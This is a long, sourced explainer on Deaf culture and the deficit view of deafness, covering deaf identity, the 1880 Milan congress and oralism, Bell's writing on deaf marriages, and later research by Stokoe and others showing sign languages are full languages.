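# Deaf culture and the view of deafness as a deficit

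## What do Deaf culture and the deficit view disagree about?

Deaf culture is the way of life shared by people who use a sign language. It has its own stories, humour, theatre, schools and manners. Many of its members see themselves as a linguistic and cultural minority, and some want to stay deaf. Most hearing people think of deafness as a medical condition that makes life harder and that doctors should prevent or treat. The two sides have argued since the nineteenth century about how to teach deaf children, whether to operate on them, and whether it is acceptable to hope for a deaf child.

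Deaf and hearing people can react very differently to the news that a baby is deaf. In Learning for Justice's *Deafness Isn't a Deficit*, an article for American teachers, a New York teacher named Wellbrock writes about a deaf colleague, Lauren, who had just learned with her husband, also deaf, that their newborn son was deaf too. Wellbrock explains that culturally Deaf parents often greet such news with joy because it means a shared language and shared experiences. At five months, the boy was already babbling with his fingers. Wellbrock's hearing friends reacted with sympathy and slumped shoulders. One of them asked whether a parent wouldn't want the best for a child, which Lauren presumably wants too.

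### deaf and Deaf

Many writers on the subject use *deaf*, with a small d, for the audiological condition of hearing little or nothing, and *Deaf*, with a capital, for people who belong to a signing community. A man who loses his hearing at seventy is deaf, but he will not be Deaf unless he learns to sign and joins that community. Even fluent signing may not be enough. Gary Kerridge, an Australian disability officer who lost his hearing as a young child, says in Dennis's *Deaf by design* (2004), a *Nature* news feature, that Deaf people still see hearing people from Deaf families as somewhat different, however well they sign.

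Not everyone likes the split between "Deaf" and "deaf". In *Lived experiences of deaf parents*, St. Clair, Rosenburg and Mercure (2025) note the debate about it and use "deaf" as the general term, keeping "Deaf" only for people who are culturally Deaf. The National Association of the Deaf's *Community and Culture* page lists more identities, including DeafBlind, DeafDisabled, hard of hearing and late-deafened, and treats the choice among them as personal.

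### The two views

The deficit view is that deafness is a lack that makes a life worse, and that people should prevent or correct it where possible. People can hold this view without looking down on deaf people. Hearing lets children pick up speech without lessons, and it lets people notice traffic, listen to music, and talk in the dark, so it seems natural to say that someone without it is missing something. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Deafness and hearing loss* (2025) gives a measured version of this view. It lists limited speech, loneliness, and poorer access to education and work among the effects of unaddressed hearing loss, and estimates that public health measures could prevent nearly 60% of hearing loss in children. It also recommends sign language training as one form of rehabilitation, so the deficit view does not by itself imply hostility to signing.

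Critics of the deficit view sometimes present a weaker argument for it than it has. In *Deafness as Disability*, Ahad Ha'am of the Israeli Deaf Studies Center reconstructs it as the argument that human bodies come with organs for hearing, so hearing is natural and deafness is a defect. He replies that this derives an *ought* from an *is*, and that the "normal" body is a standard somebody picked. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the WHO's case, which rests on what hearing loss does to people and would be just as strong if nobody thought hearing especially natural. Ahad Ha'am has a stronger objection, which is that experts judge deaf lives without asking deaf people. One of his examples is Tony Batten, a surgeon in Newfoundland who fitted cochlear implants (devices that stimulate the auditory nerve electrically and give a partial sense of hearing). In 2009 Batten told a reporter that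 deafness was on its way to eradication there, and he spoke of a dying culture.

On the cultural view, Deaf people are a minority with its own language and way of life, and their disadvantages come mainly from how society treats them. Sign languages have their own grammar and are as complex as spoken ones. *A Scoping Review of Literacy Interventions Using Signed Languages* estimates that signers around the world use between 150 and 300 of them. Whether this makes Deaf people a minority is a separate question, but someone can hold the cultural view and still accept the results of a hearing test. Mitchell (2016), in *Demographics for Deaf Education*, distinguishes medical, social and cultural perspectives on deafness and observes that all of them accept that deaf people's hearing is limited and that this has consequences. From the social perspective, many of the consequences come from the surroundings,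 such as an office partition that hides a colleague's face or a video without captions. The cultural perspective adds that when signers are together, they arrange things to suit themselves. For example, they stamp on the floor or flash the lights to get attention, and nobody finds it rude.

The two sides can agree that deaf people hear less and that many of them have a harder time. They disagree about how much of this difficulty comes from hearing less and how much from how other people behave, and about whether any disadvantage would remain if other people behaved better.

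Evidence that society causes some of the difficulties deaf people face is easy to find. St. Clair and colleagues surveyed 37 deaf parents, nearly all in Britain and the United States. About 61% had found it difficult to get accessible information about pregnancy and child development, most often because nobody had provided an interpreter. One mother who gave birth without an interpreter didn't know when her child had been born. Some parents had met doctors who worried that their children might be deaf too. Even so, 82% were moderately or extremely confident as parents. The researchers recruited largely through social media, deaf charities and deaf news sites, so the sample may over-represent well-connected parents. This kind of survey also can't measure how much difficulty would remain if every clinic had an interpreter on call, which is what the two sides would most like to know.

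### How many people, and which ones

Hearing loss is very common, but few people who have it are Deaf. Audiologists measure a person's hearing threshold, the faintest sound they can detect, in decibels (dB). A higher threshold means worse hearing. The WHO treats a threshold of 20 dB or lower in both ears as normal and calls a loss disabling when it exceeds 35 dB in the better ear. The degrees of loss are mild, moderate, moderately severe, severe and profound. People with a mild to severe loss are hard of hearing and usually speak. Most people the WHO calls deaf have a profound loss and hear very little or nothing. Worldwide, 430 million people have a disabling loss, including 34 million children.

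Most people with hearing loss acquired it late. *How many deaf people are there in the United States?* (2006) estimates that nearly 10 million Americans are hard of hearing and close to 1 million are functionally deaf. More than half of the combined group were 65 or older, and less than 4% were under 18. Age at onset matters as much as degree, because a person who goes deaf at seventy already has a language, and friends and family who speak it. A child born deaf into a speaking household cannot overhear the talk that other children learn from. Unless the family finds another way to communicate, the child risks language deprivation, which means growing up without full access to any language during the years when people normally acquire their first.

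About 500,000 Deaf Americans use American Sign Language (ASL), according to Char and McKee (2024) in *Understanding the Health Care Needs of the Deaf Community Through Medical Interpreters*. That is fewer than one in twenty of the Americans with some hearing loss, based on the 2006 estimates. In Australia, 16,245 people reported in the 2021 national census that they used Auslan, the local sign language, at home, according to Deaf Australia's *Understanding Auslan signers through the 2022 Deaf Census*. All such totals are rough. Mitchell and his colleagues looked for a reliable count of ASL users and found that many people had used the number of deaf Americans as the number of signers. This produced figures that were far too high and also left out signers who can hear.

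### Who the parents are

The great majority of deaf children have hearing parents, though estimates of the share vary. In *Chasing the mythical ten percent*, Mitchell and Karchmer (2004) checked the decades-old claim that one deaf child in ten has a deaf parent against a national survey of deaf and hard of hearing pupils from 1999–2000. Among pupils in special education, fewer than 5% had a parent whom the survey recorded as deaf. The data are old and leave out children who got no special education, so the figure is not exact for all deaf children. Looser estimates still circulate. Learning for Justice says four in five deaf children are born to hearing parents, and the deaf theatre director Paula Garfield puts the figure at 90%.

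This makes Deaf people an unusual minority. Children in most minorities get their language and customs from their parents, which social scientists call vertical transmission. The deaf novelist Sara Nović (2026), in *Read an excerpt from Sara Nović’s Mother Tongue*, writes that deaf children with hearing parents rarely get anything this way. A lucky few have a deaf teacher or mentor to learn from (oblique transmission). Most of the others learn signing and Deaf culture late, from deaf people their own age (horizontal transmission), or never learn them. Garfield, in *I’d never been taught anything about deaf people throughout history*, recalls that she didn't meet a deaf adult until she was six, and that she expected to grow up hearing, like her parents.

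It also means that hearing people make most of the decisions. Screening in the United States identifies more than 6,500 deaf or hard of hearing babies a year, according to HRSA, a federal health agency. If Mitchell and Karchmer's share held for these babies, only about 300 would have a deaf parent. Many of the others go home with people who know nothing about deafness. One parent in *Enablers and barriers for hearing parents with deaf children*, an interview study from Wales, had never met a deaf person before the diagnosis. Yet such parents decide whether the child will sign, whether a surgeon will operate and which school to try. For about a century, most of the educators they could ask believed in oralism, which meant teaching through speech and lip-reading and keeping signing out of the classroom. Mitchell and Karchmer found that parents' hearing status strongly predicted whether a child's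 schooling used sign, through its link to whether the family regularly signed at home.

A Deaf adult who objects to a treatment for deaf children is therefore usually talking about someone else's child. The child's hearing parents often accept or reject a way of life they have never seen.

### Four preferences

People discussing "what Deaf people want" tend to conflate four preferences: to sign, to refuse treatment for one's own deafness, to decline it for one's child, and to have a deaf child. A person can easily have one without the others.

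Nović's adopted son signs fluently, wears neon hearing aids and loves noise. According to Kirkus Reviews, when his mother introduces him as hard of hearing, he protests that he is deaf. Ted Supalla, a sign language researcher who was born deaf, has hearing children who sign with him, and he sees nothing wrong with wanting deaf ones. Dennis reports that most deaf people would be content with a hearing child.

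Some deaf parents would be content with a deaf child, while others actively want one. In *Why medical professionals should mind their language when discussing deafness* (Withey, 2015), a deaf mother recalls a stranger at a play centre who was delighted to learn that her son could hear. The mother tried to explain that it wouldn't matter if he were deaf. The deaf couple whom Dennis calls John and Karen badly wanted a deaf baby. Genetic testing showed that this was very unlikely, because their deafness came from recessive mutations in different genes, and a child would need two mutated copies of the same gene. They were devastated, and two years passed before they started trying for a child.

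Few people go that far. At a conference of culturally Deaf people in England in 1997, the genetic counsellor Anna Middleton collected questionnaires from 87 delegates. Fourteen were interested in prenatal testing for deafness, and four of those said they would prefer a deaf child. The sample was small, and the many activists in it should, if anything, have raised the number.

Parents' reasons for wanting a deaf child do not settle whether that child should be treated. Sharon Duchesneau and Candace McCullough, a Deaf couple in Maryland, conceived a son with sperm from a deaf friend because they wanted a deaf baby. Spriggs recounts that when the boy was four months old, tests suggested some remaining hearing in his right ear, and a doctor advised trying a hearing aid straight away to give him a head start on spoken English.

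The preferences also differ in whom they affect. Adults who sign or turn down an implant are mostly choosing for themselves, but parents who decline treatment for a baby, or try to have a deaf one, are choosing for the child. A good argument for not interfering with the adult's choice may therefore not justify the parents' choice.

### Error, distortion or value

Someone who thinks John and Karen's wish was misguided might mean that the couple had their facts wrong. Dennis gives the usual reasoning behind such a wish, which is that a deaf child will have at least as rich an emotional life as a hearing one, and that deaf parents will communicate better with the child. If these claims turned out to be false, and the couple gave up the wish on learning so, then the wish rested on a factual error.

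Or they might mean that circumstances had distorted the preference. Kerridge describes deaf children who spend years isolated among hearing people, then learn to sign, are accepted for the first time and become strongly attached to Deaf life. A sceptic can call that attachment an adaptive preference, one that people form because the alternatives are out of reach and that is therefore suspect. More information would not remove such a preference, though a kinder hearing world might have kept it from forming. This explanation fits some people better than others. One parent in the survey by St. Clair and colleagues was the fourth deaf generation of the family, had married into a family with six, and was cheerful about both the deaf world at home and the hearing world at work. It is hard to see that person as someone who chose the company of signers because hearing people had rejected them.

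The remaining possibility is that the wish expresses a value, something the couple would still care about if they had the facts right and had other options. Carol Padden, a linguist born deaf to deaf parents, told Dennis that within ten minutes of meeting another Deaf person she may know a great deal about their family and personal life, and that she has to remind herself not to expect this of hearing colleagues. Someone who has experienced both kinds of relationship and wants the closer kind with their own child need not be confused. A single wish can also combine an underlying value with a false belief.

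Hearing people's preferences can be questioned in the same way. In the University of Bristol's *Deaf Child*, a hearing parent recalls taking a newly diagnosed daughter home. The parents looked at her and cried, and wondered whether she would ever find a job or marry. The parent later called this ignorance, since they had never met a deaf person before. They may well have gone on wishing that she could hear, but much of their despair came from a factual error about her prospects.

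A value learner, an AI system that tries to infer what people value from what they do and say, will respond differently to the same behavior depending on which of these readings it adopts. It will try to help John and Karen if it treats their disappointment as reflecting a value, but it will discount their wish and may work against it if it treats the disappointment as an error or a distortion.

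## What did the Milan congress of 1880 decide, and what did schools do afterwards?

In September 1880 an international congress of teachers in Milan declared that schools should teach deaf children through speech, not signs. The congress had no power over any school, and schools in several countries had already started teaching through speech. Many Deaf people still regard it as the event that drove their languages out of the classroom for most of a century.

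### French signs and German speech

Charles-Michel de l'Épée, a French priest, opened a school in Paris in 1760 where he taught deaf children through signs. La Vie des idées (2022) explains that access to society for deaf people in France came to depend on mastering both signing and written French. Samuel Heinicke, who opened a school in Leipzig in 1778, taught through speech. He declared all other methods useless and pernicious, according to Hutchison's *Oralism*, a history of the Scottish schools. Teachers came to call the two approaches the French and German methods.

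Thomas Braidwood's school in Edinburgh, which opened in 1760, became famous for teaching deaf children to speak. Samuel Johnson visited in the 1770s and wrote that it was hardly a figure of speech to say the pupils heard with the eye. Laurent Clerc, a deaf teacher from the Paris school, suspected that most of Braidwood's pupils were rich and merely hard of hearing. Critics of speech teaching kept repeating Clerc's objection, because a child who hears a little, or who could hear until the age of five, has a large advantage in learning to talk.

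Clerc went to America and, with Thomas Hopkins Gallaudet and Mason Fitch Cogswell, founded the country's first permanent school for deaf children in 1817 at Hartford, Connecticut, according to Gallaudet University's *Establishing a College for the Deaf, 1864–1910*. Most of the American schools that followed taught in signs, and many of their teachers were deaf. Alexander Graham Bell's 1883 paper *Upon the Formation of a Deaf Variety of the Human Race* reported that 154 of the country's 481 teachers of deaf children were deaf themselves. Bell, who invented the telephone and had taught deaf pupils, thought this was far too many.

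### Who went to Milan

Much of what people know about how the congress was run comes from *The Milan Convention*, an angry account published four months later by Edward Miner Gallaudet, who was on the losing side. Gallaudet, Thomas's hearing son, headed the college for deaf students in Washington and attended as one of five American delegates.

He traced the congress to the Pereire Society, a Paris association that promoted speech teaching. The society was named after Jacob Rodrigues Pereire, an early teacher of speech to deaf pupils. His descendants, who were wealthy bankers, paid for the society and a school. In 1878 a small meeting in Paris, influenced by the society, appointed a committee to arrange a larger one. Eleven of its twelve members came from France, and most were keen oralists. The committee chose Milan, where two schools that had once used de l'Épée's method had spent ten years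 emphasizing speech as much as possible. The abbé Giulio Tarra, who ran one of these schools, became president of the congress, and a teacher from the other became its secretary.

Of the 164 active members, 87 were Italian and 56 French. The two Milan schools alone had 46 seats. Gallaudet complained that the five Americans represented 51 schools with over 6,000 pupils, more than all the other delegates combined. His comparison slightly overstates the American share because it counts only schools represented at the congress. Bell's figures for 1882 show nearly three times as many deaf pupils in foreign schools as in American ones.

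Very few delegates were deaf, and sources differ on how many. The British Deaf History Society says one or two. *Revisitar o Congresso de Milão (1880) e colocar (dez/des) verdades em suspenso* (Rodrigues, Vieira-Machado and Olmo, 2023) identifies four from the official minutes: Felice Carbonera of Milan, James Denison of Washington, Claudius Forestier of Lyon and a Paris teacher named Théobald. All four were full members with a vote, contrary to a story common in Brazil that deaf teachers could not vote. Not all of them favoured signs. Carbonera sent a letter supporting speech teaching, which the secretary printed with the minutes.

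The congress discussed teaching methods for three full days. Tarra spoke for more than two hours on two successive days. By the British Deaf History Society's count, only three of the twelve speakers defended signs: Gallaudet, his brother Thomas, a clergyman, and Richard Elliott, headmaster of a London school. Gallaudet asked for a combined system in which some schools would teach through speech and others would take the children who could not succeed that way. A Belgian priest, Monseigneur De Haerne, had written a paper on the combined system, but the organisers did not schedule a reading.

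The outcome was still not quite certain. Rodrigues and colleagues report from the minutes that Tarra broke off one session after noticing that opinion the day before had leaned towards a mixed method. Many of the French delegates belonged to a Catholic teaching order, the Brothers of St. Gabriel, and Gallaudet says that many of them told him or others privately that teachers could not do without signs. Late in the debate, one of the brothers announced that he had converted to pure speech and thanked Eugène Pereire, the head of the family, for paying the brothers' way to Milan. None of them voted against the oral method. Gallaudet had strong reasons to portray this unfavourably, but Rodrigues and colleagues, who set out to correct exaggerations about Milan, also conclude that the oralists won partly through manoeuvres.

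### The resolutions

The congress first resolved that the oral method should have preference, because speech had an "incontestable superiority" over signs in restoring deaf people to society and giving them a better command of language. Its second resolution gave preference to the *pure* oral method, speech without signs, on the grounds that using speech and signs together harmed speech, lip-reading and precision of ideas.

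The first resolution passed by 160 votes to 4 and the second by 150 to 16. Rodrigues and colleagues found vote counts in only one of the contemporary reports they studied, the *Report of the proceedings of the International Congress* by Kinsey, who trained teachers in the German method near London. Nobody disputes that the majorities were huge, but the exact counts are a little odd. Gallaudet wrote that only the Americans and Elliott opposed the resolutions, which would make six opponents, and the second vote's total is two more than the number of active members. Honorary members could vote on some questions, which may explain the extra two.

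Six more resolutions followed, and Van Asch, who ran a school for deaf children in New Zealand, sent the full set to his education minister. The delegates asked governments to ensure that every deaf child was educated. They recommended admitting children between eight and ten, keeping them for at least seven years, and giving no teacher more than ten pupils. They also advised schools to switch to speech gradually. Each year's new pupils would form a speaking class, "absolutely separated" from older children who signed, until the last signers had left.

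The Milan resolutions express only a preference, and Vieira-Machado and Rodrigues (2022), in *Looking Again at the International Congress of Education for the Deaf*, object that the original documents do not support the common claim that the congress banned sign language. Gallaudet, who attended, nevertheless read the first two resolutions together as prohibiting all use of signs in teaching. Some delegates admitted that teachers would need "natural" gestures with beginners, and the secretary proposed a resolution limiting these, but the stricter oralists refused to accept it. The separation of new pupils from signers makes little sense unless the aim was to stop signing from passing to the next generation of children. The word "ban" misstates the congress's powers and wording, but it fairly describes what the majority hoped would happen in schools.

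### The oralists' case

The oralists started from the fact that deaf people live among hearing people. Susanna Hull, who ran a private school in London, told the congress that signers could mix only with the limited circle of people who had learned to sign, whereas someone who spoke and read lips could converse freely at home, in society and in church. For most deaf children, that circle did not include their own parents. In their sixth resolution, the delegates also cited reports of former pupils who, long after leaving school, answered questions clearly and read lips with ease.

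Gallaudet replied that Hull had forgotten writing and the finger alphabet, which many hearing people learned quickly. He described a man from Natick, Massachusetts, born deaf, who had spent six years at Hartford and never learned to speak. The man had worked in a shoe factory for eighteen years, supported himself comfortably, and had more hearing friends who could fingerspell than he could count. Gallaudet had picked this example, just as the oralists had picked their successes. He accepted that speech was better for those who could acquire it, given ample money, many teachers and long schooling. But he didn't think a child with four or five years of school in a class of twenty had those advantages.

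The oralists also held that signs did harm. They argued partly that speech is slow and tiring for a deaf child to learn, and that a child with an easier way to communicate will use it. Hutchison cites the historian Olive Checkland's observation that Scottish pupils who had learned to spell on their fingers rarely persevered with speech. That is believable, and it gave oralists a real reason to keep the easier method out of the classroom. It also shows how much the children preferred that method. The Edinburgh Institution had reported in 1872 that deaf people took no pleasure in speaking aloud and would rather write or use their fingers.

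The other part was the belief, held by many oralists, that deaf people could learn to think only through spoken language, as Benvenuto (2013) explains in *Les banquets des sourds-muets au xixe siècle*. As evidence, Tarra told the congress that he had taught religion in signs for years and had become convinced that his pupils were picking up only "grossly material images" of the abstract ideas he meant to convey. Gallaudet answered that anyone who said this must be a beginner at signing. His own mother was deaf and had only three years of schooling, yet she kept up a large correspondence into extreme old age. An English oralist, B. St. John Ackers, claimed that Gallaudet had admitted to him that her letters never lost their "deaf-mutisms". Gallaudet said her English was usually correct. Neither man had made the comparison they needed, between the writing of signing pupils and that of similar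 pupils taught through speech.

The oralists pointed to their pupils' results, which probably swayed more delegates than any speech at the congress. Pupils of the Milan schools took public examinations for two days before the congress, and the organisers kept half of each congress day free for visits to the schools. The French delegate Adolphe Franck wrote that the children answered spoken questions as fast as if they had heard them. *The Times* of London reported that they all replied aloud, without gestures.

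Gallaudet watched these examinations and called them mere exhibitions. The examinations closely followed a printed programme, and many children began to answer before the examiner had finished the question. Teachers chose who would answer, questioning some pupils at length and others hardly at all. Nobody told the audience which children had been born deaf and which had learned to talk before losing their hearing, so visitors could not tell what the teaching had achieved.

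Even if every child on show had been born deaf, that would have shown only that some deaf children learn to speak well, not that schools should teach all deaf children this way. Kinsey voted for the pure oral method, but the paper he had written for the congress did not recommend it for every deaf child. He proposed speech for the "simply deaf" and signs for those who also had weak eyesight, a very weak constitution, malformed speech organs or "defective brain power". Gallaudet was delighted, because a teacher could put a great many pupils into those categories. He said that some of the best speech teachers in Europe believed that the children who could not succeed in speech outnumbered those who could.

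### What schools did next

By 1895 England had largely gone over to speech. Scotland, which had sent nobody to Milan, had not. Hutchison gives figures compiled by W. H. Addison's school in Glasgow, where "manual" means signing and finger spelling:

| Share of deaf pupils, 1895 | Oral | Manual | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| Scotland | 16% | 20% | 64% |

Scottish schools had tried speech teaching and found it expensive. Alexander Pender, the headmaster at Aberdeen, spent a holiday in 1883 learning the method at a school in Ealing. Three teachers and four resident students taught the school's thirteen boys, and its pupils included a nobleman's daughter and the children of a banker and a brewer. Pender reported that the method was too expensive for working men's children, but he asked for a hand mirror and a tongue spatula and tried it anyway. The Glasgow school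 estimated that a child could become proficient in signs in about six years but needed nine for lip-reading. John Kerr, a government inspector, worried about what else children weren't learning in the meantime.

Deaf teachers lost jobs because schools turned to teaching speech. A teacher who cannot hear a pupil's pronunciation cannot easily correct it, and oralists did not want signers in the classroom. Hutchison concludes that many institutions shut deaf teachers out. The British Deaf History Society's claim that all deaf teachers lost their posts after Milan is too strong, because the school in Dundee had a deaf headmaster, James Barland, who took over from its deaf founder in 1880.

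Some schools also restricted pupils' signing. In 1886 the Edinburgh Institution, under a new headmaster, Edward Illingworth, reported that it forbade signing in the schoolroom and discouraged it at all times. Pupils who failed at speech moved to a "Silent (not Sign)" class and learned through writing and finger spelling. By 1903 Illingworth had changed his mind. He told the Aberdeen school that great numbers of deaf children would never speak distinctly or lip-read with any accuracy. He wrote that it was "the essence of cruelty" to keep the speech pupils apart and forbid them to communicate except by speech, because they arrived with no language and needed years to learn enough to hold a conversation. Until then, they could exchange ideas only through signs they invented themselves.

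Where some schools taught through speech and others through sign, being taught in sign could come to be seen as a failure. In 1914 the Aberdeen school board, which taught through speech, proposed to take every deaf child first and send those who could not benefit to the older signing institution. The institution protested that it would become a dump for "the incapables and undesirables". The plan would also have made it unfair to compare the two schools' results, because a school that keeps the children who do well and sends the rest elsewhere will look better even if its teaching is no better.

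American schools were slower to change. Fewer than 9% of American pupils were in purely oral schools in 1882. A fuller count in May 1883 found that 14% used speech as their classroom language, 18% had occasional speech lessons in signing schools, and 68% had no speech teaching. Gallaudet's college kept using signs. In the following decades many American schools turned to speech, though the combined system never died out. Oralists dominated the international congresses until 1963, according to Gallaudet University. The World Federation of the Deaf's *UNESCO* page dates the formal rejection of the Milan ideas to a congress in Vancouver in 2010.

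### Did Milan cause the change?

Much of Europe was already teaching through speech before the Milan congress. Bell reported that in 1882, two years after the congress, 12,662 of 19,318 deaf pupils outside the United States, or more than 65%, were in purely oral schools. A school that followed the delegates' advice to add one speaking class a year, in a course of seven or eight years, would have had only about a quarter of its pupils in speaking classes by then. Most of the 12,662 must therefore have been in schools that had switched to speech before the congress, unless schools moved much faster than the delegates advised.

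In Scotland, too, schools began teaching speech before the Milan congress. Aberdeen and Glasgow started speech lessons in the 1870s, and Edinburgh formed an oral class in 1879. Within two years, three-quarters of Glasgow's 117 pupils were learning through speech, but the school then became less enthusiastic. It responded to Milan by expressing "very grave doubts" about giving up signs, and in 1881 it put the signing charts back into its annual reports. Hutchison attributes Edinburgh's later move to pure speech mainly to the change of headmaster. The common influence was a belief that speech was modern and scientific and that signs belonged to the past. School directors also knew that donors liked to hear deaf children talk.

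The congress probably mattered most in France, where the vote went against what many schools were doing. The institute at Angers had taught entirely in signs since its foundation and had to work out how to teach through speech after the vote. Benvenuto describes oralists driving signs out of French classrooms after 1880. Elsewhere, the congress gave speech teachers an authority to cite. *The Times* said that no more representative body could have met, and a school governor reading that would not have known that two local schools held more than a quarter of the seats.

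### Bell and the "deaf variety"

The Milan delegates said that speech was better for deaf children. Three years later, Bell, who had not been at Milan, gave American oralists a new argument. He said that signing schools were also a danger to the population, because they led deaf people to marry one another.

Bell presented his memoir to the National Academy of Sciences in November 1883. He found in school records that deaf people usually married each other. At Hartford, 693 of 2,106 pupils had known deaf relatives, and across six institutions the share was nearly 30%. Reasoning from animal breeding, he concluded that if people born deaf kept marrying each other for generations, a deaf variety of the human race should result. He also treated recurring surnames as a sign of kinship. Greenwald and Van Cleve (2014), in *A Deaf Variety of the Human Race*, cite a later finding that six of the seven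 most common surnames at the Illinois school were among the ten most common in the country. However, Bell had allowed for common names such as Smith and Brown, and put more weight on rarer ones, such as those of the eleven Lovejoys at Hartford.

The biology in Bell's warning was weak. Gallaudet University's *History Through Deaf Eyes* notes that other researchers soon showed that only a small percentage of deaf people have deaf children. Two deaf parents often carry mutations in different genes, as John and Karen did, and many people are deaf because of illness. Oralists nevertheless kept repeating the warning for years.

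Bell's account of how deaf people came to form a community has lasted better. He wrote that someone who wanted to create a deaf race would gather deaf children in boarding schools, hold reunions, print newspapers of deaf people's news, and teach the children to think in a language their neighbours didn't know. American schools and deaf associations were already doing all of this. A supporter of the cultural view could use the same list to explain how Deaf culture grew.

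Bell regarded deaf adults' preference for each other's company as an evil, and he blamed separate schooling. He argued that it had accustomed them to a social world that did not exist outside, which they then tried to rebuild. This is close to calling their attachment an adaptive preference. But showing where a preference came from does not show that it is a mistake. Hearing people also tend to prefer the company they grew up with, and Bell did not think their preference needed correcting. He did acknowledge that prejudice kept deaf people apart from others, and mentioned a stranger in Alabama who was alarmed by a deaf man's gestures and shot him dead in 1857.

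Bell considered laws against deaf marriages but doubted that they were advisable, although writers often say he wanted a ban. He wrote that a law forbidding people born deaf to marry each other "would go a long way towards checking the evil", but that nobody could reliably prove a person had been born deaf. He thought a ban on marriages between members of families with more than one deaf person would be more practicable, but said it would need much better statistics to justify it. He also feared that such laws would only lead couples to live together unmarried. He recommended instead removing what he took to be the causes of these marriages, through small day schools close to home, some lessons alongside hearing children, speech and lip-reading for every pupil, and an end to sign language and deaf teachers.

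According to the writer Andrew Solomon, Alexander Graham Bell tried to persuade deaf people not to marry each other but opposed sterilising them. Greenwald and Van Cleve argue that later in life he worked to thwart eugenicists, who wanted to improve the population by controlling reproduction, when they tried to restrict deaf people's right to have children. Bell's mother and wife were both deaf. When George Sanders, a deaf man whom he treated almost as a son, wanted to marry Lucy Swett, who was also deaf, Bell gave them his blessing despite his own advice. They had two hard-of-hearing daughters.

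## How did oralism come to be judged a mistake?

The oralists who won at the Milan congress in 1880 believed that signs were too crude for abstract thought, that signing held deaf children back, and that speech alone would prepare nearly all of them for life among hearing people. Researchers did little to test these beliefs until the 1960s. By 1980 the evidence against them was strong, but the teachers' international congresses took another thirty years to formally reject the Milan resolutions.

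### Stokoe and the parts of a sign

William Stokoe was a professor of English literature at Gallaudet's college in Washington who knew very little about signing when he arrived. The staff used signs in English word order. According to *A History of Sign Linguistics* (van der Hulst and Sandler, 2025), Stokoe noticed that the students signed quite differently among themselves. One teacher complained to him that her students hardly ever answered her signed questions the first time. She had been tracing a question mark in the air, according to British Deaf News. Stokoe pointed out that the students asked a question by keeping their hands up at neck level at the end of the sentence, and that dropping the hands made it a statement.

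In 1960 Stokoe published an analysis of deaf students' language, which he called American Sign Language. He showed that each sign combines a handshape, a location on or near the body, and a movement. Until then, most people who had thought about signs took each one to be a single picture drawn with the hands.

For example, the ASL signs THINK and KNOW have the same location and movement and differ only in handshape, according to *Phonological development in American Sign Language-signing children*. THINK and DISAPPOINT have the same handshape and movement, but THINK is made at the forehead and DISAPPOINT at the chin. Linguists call two words that differ in only one such element a minimal pair. The English words *key* and *tea* are also a minimal pair because they differ only in their first sound.

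Moving the hand from forehead to chin turns a sign into an unrelated word. If signs were pictures, the move should produce a slightly different picture of the same thing. The chin location has no meaning by itself, just as the sound *k* has none. Sign languages, like spoken ones, build meaningful words out of a small stock of meaningless pieces. Linguists call this duality of patterning, and in 1960 they regarded it as a hallmark of human language found only in speech.

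Such a system can make many words from few parts. Stokoe's notation had symbols for 19 handshapes, 12 locations and 24 movements, which would give 5,472 combinations if a language allowed all of them. The dictionary he published in 1965 with two deaf colleagues, Dorothy Casterline and Carl Croneberg, listed about 2,500 signs.

Stokoe's work undermined the complaint of Tarra, the president at Milan, that signs gave his pupils only "grossly material images" of abstract ideas. Many signs do resemble what they mean, but in the 1970s Edward Klima and Ursula Bellugi, who led a research group at the Salk Institute in California, found that hearing people who didn't know the language could not guess the meanings of such signs, even when they shared the signers' culture. Klima and Bellugi also investigated whether the parts Stokoe had identified in signs existed in signers' minds or only in his notation,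 a question he had left open. Their tests of signers' short-term memory and their study of "slips of the hand", the signing equivalent of slips of the tongue, both suggested that signers store and produce signs as combinations of parts.

Stokoe got little support at first, even at Gallaudet, where most of his colleagues disliked the work. Bernard Tervoort, a Dutch priest and linguist who had studied deaf pupils' private signing in the 1950s, still doubted in 1973 that Stokoe had conclusively shown ASL to be a true language. Another Dutch priest, Anthony van Uden, was a leading oralist. Graham Turner, a British professor of interpreting studies, quotes him as writing in 1977 that signs kept thinking "much too concrete".

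An oralist could have accepted Stokoe's conclusion that signing is a language without changing anything in the classroom. Signing might still have been the wrong language for a deaf child who would live among people who speak, and researchers had to study children to find out.

### Deaf children who signed from birth

A few deaf children had always grown up signing, because their parents were deaf. If signing did harm, these children should have been the worst affected. In the 1960s, American researchers compared them with deaf children of hearing parents who had grown up with speech. *Sign language and the education of deaf pupils*, a history from the British Association of Teachers of the Deaf (BATOD), cites studies by Stuckless and Birch in 1966 and Meadow in 1968. In both, the children of deaf parents did better on several assessments.

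Meadow wrote in *Early Manual Communication in Relation to the Deaf Child's Intellectual, Social, and Communicative Functioning* that the basic impoverishment of deafness "is not lack of hearing but lack of language". A hearing four-year-old knew between 2,000 and 3,000 words, while a four-year-old who had been profoundly deaf since infancy might know only a few.

These comparisons can't show that signing caused the whole difference, because deaf parents differ from hearing parents in other ways. They know how to get a deaf child's attention, and a deaf baby is less likely to come as a shock to them. Their children are also more likely to have inherited their deafness, whereas some children of hearing parents lost their hearing through illnesses that can damage more than the ears. But most deaf parents had themselves been badly taught at school, so they probably had less English to pass on.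 Gregory and Watson (2018) conclude in *Reading and Deaf Children* that the better reading of deaf parents' children does not prove that signing helps with reading, but that signing clearly did not hold them back. That was enough to undermine the oralists' case, because they had said that signing did harm.

Later studies addressed some of the confounders. Some researchers suspected that a developing brain needs sound, and that silence explained why many deaf children did poorly on tests of memory and planning. In an evidence review for the British Deaf Association, Young, Rogers and colleagues (2025) report that deaf children who learn good signing from birth do about as well as hearing children on such tests, and sometimes better. If silence were the cause, these children should have had the same trouble as other deaf children.

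The review also describes a study by Courtin (2000) of whether deaf children aged five to eight could work out what other people know and believe. Children of deaf parents did best, followed by children whose hearing parents signed, then children whose hearing parents used only speech. The last two groups both had hearing parents, so having deaf parents cannot explain the gap between them. Families who choose to sign may still differ in other ways from families who don't.

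### What oral schools achieved

Reuben Conrad, an Oxford psychologist who specialised in memory, wondered how deaf children remember words if they can't remember the sounds, and he set out to test every deaf school-leaver in the country. He published the results in 1979 in *The Deaf School Child*. Gregory and Watson put his sample at 359 pupils aged between 15 and 16½, while the University of Bristol's *Reading Results so far* gives 460. According to Gregory, in *Deaf studies, research and the education of deaf pupils*, the sample was most of the deaf and partially hearing pupils who left school in one year.

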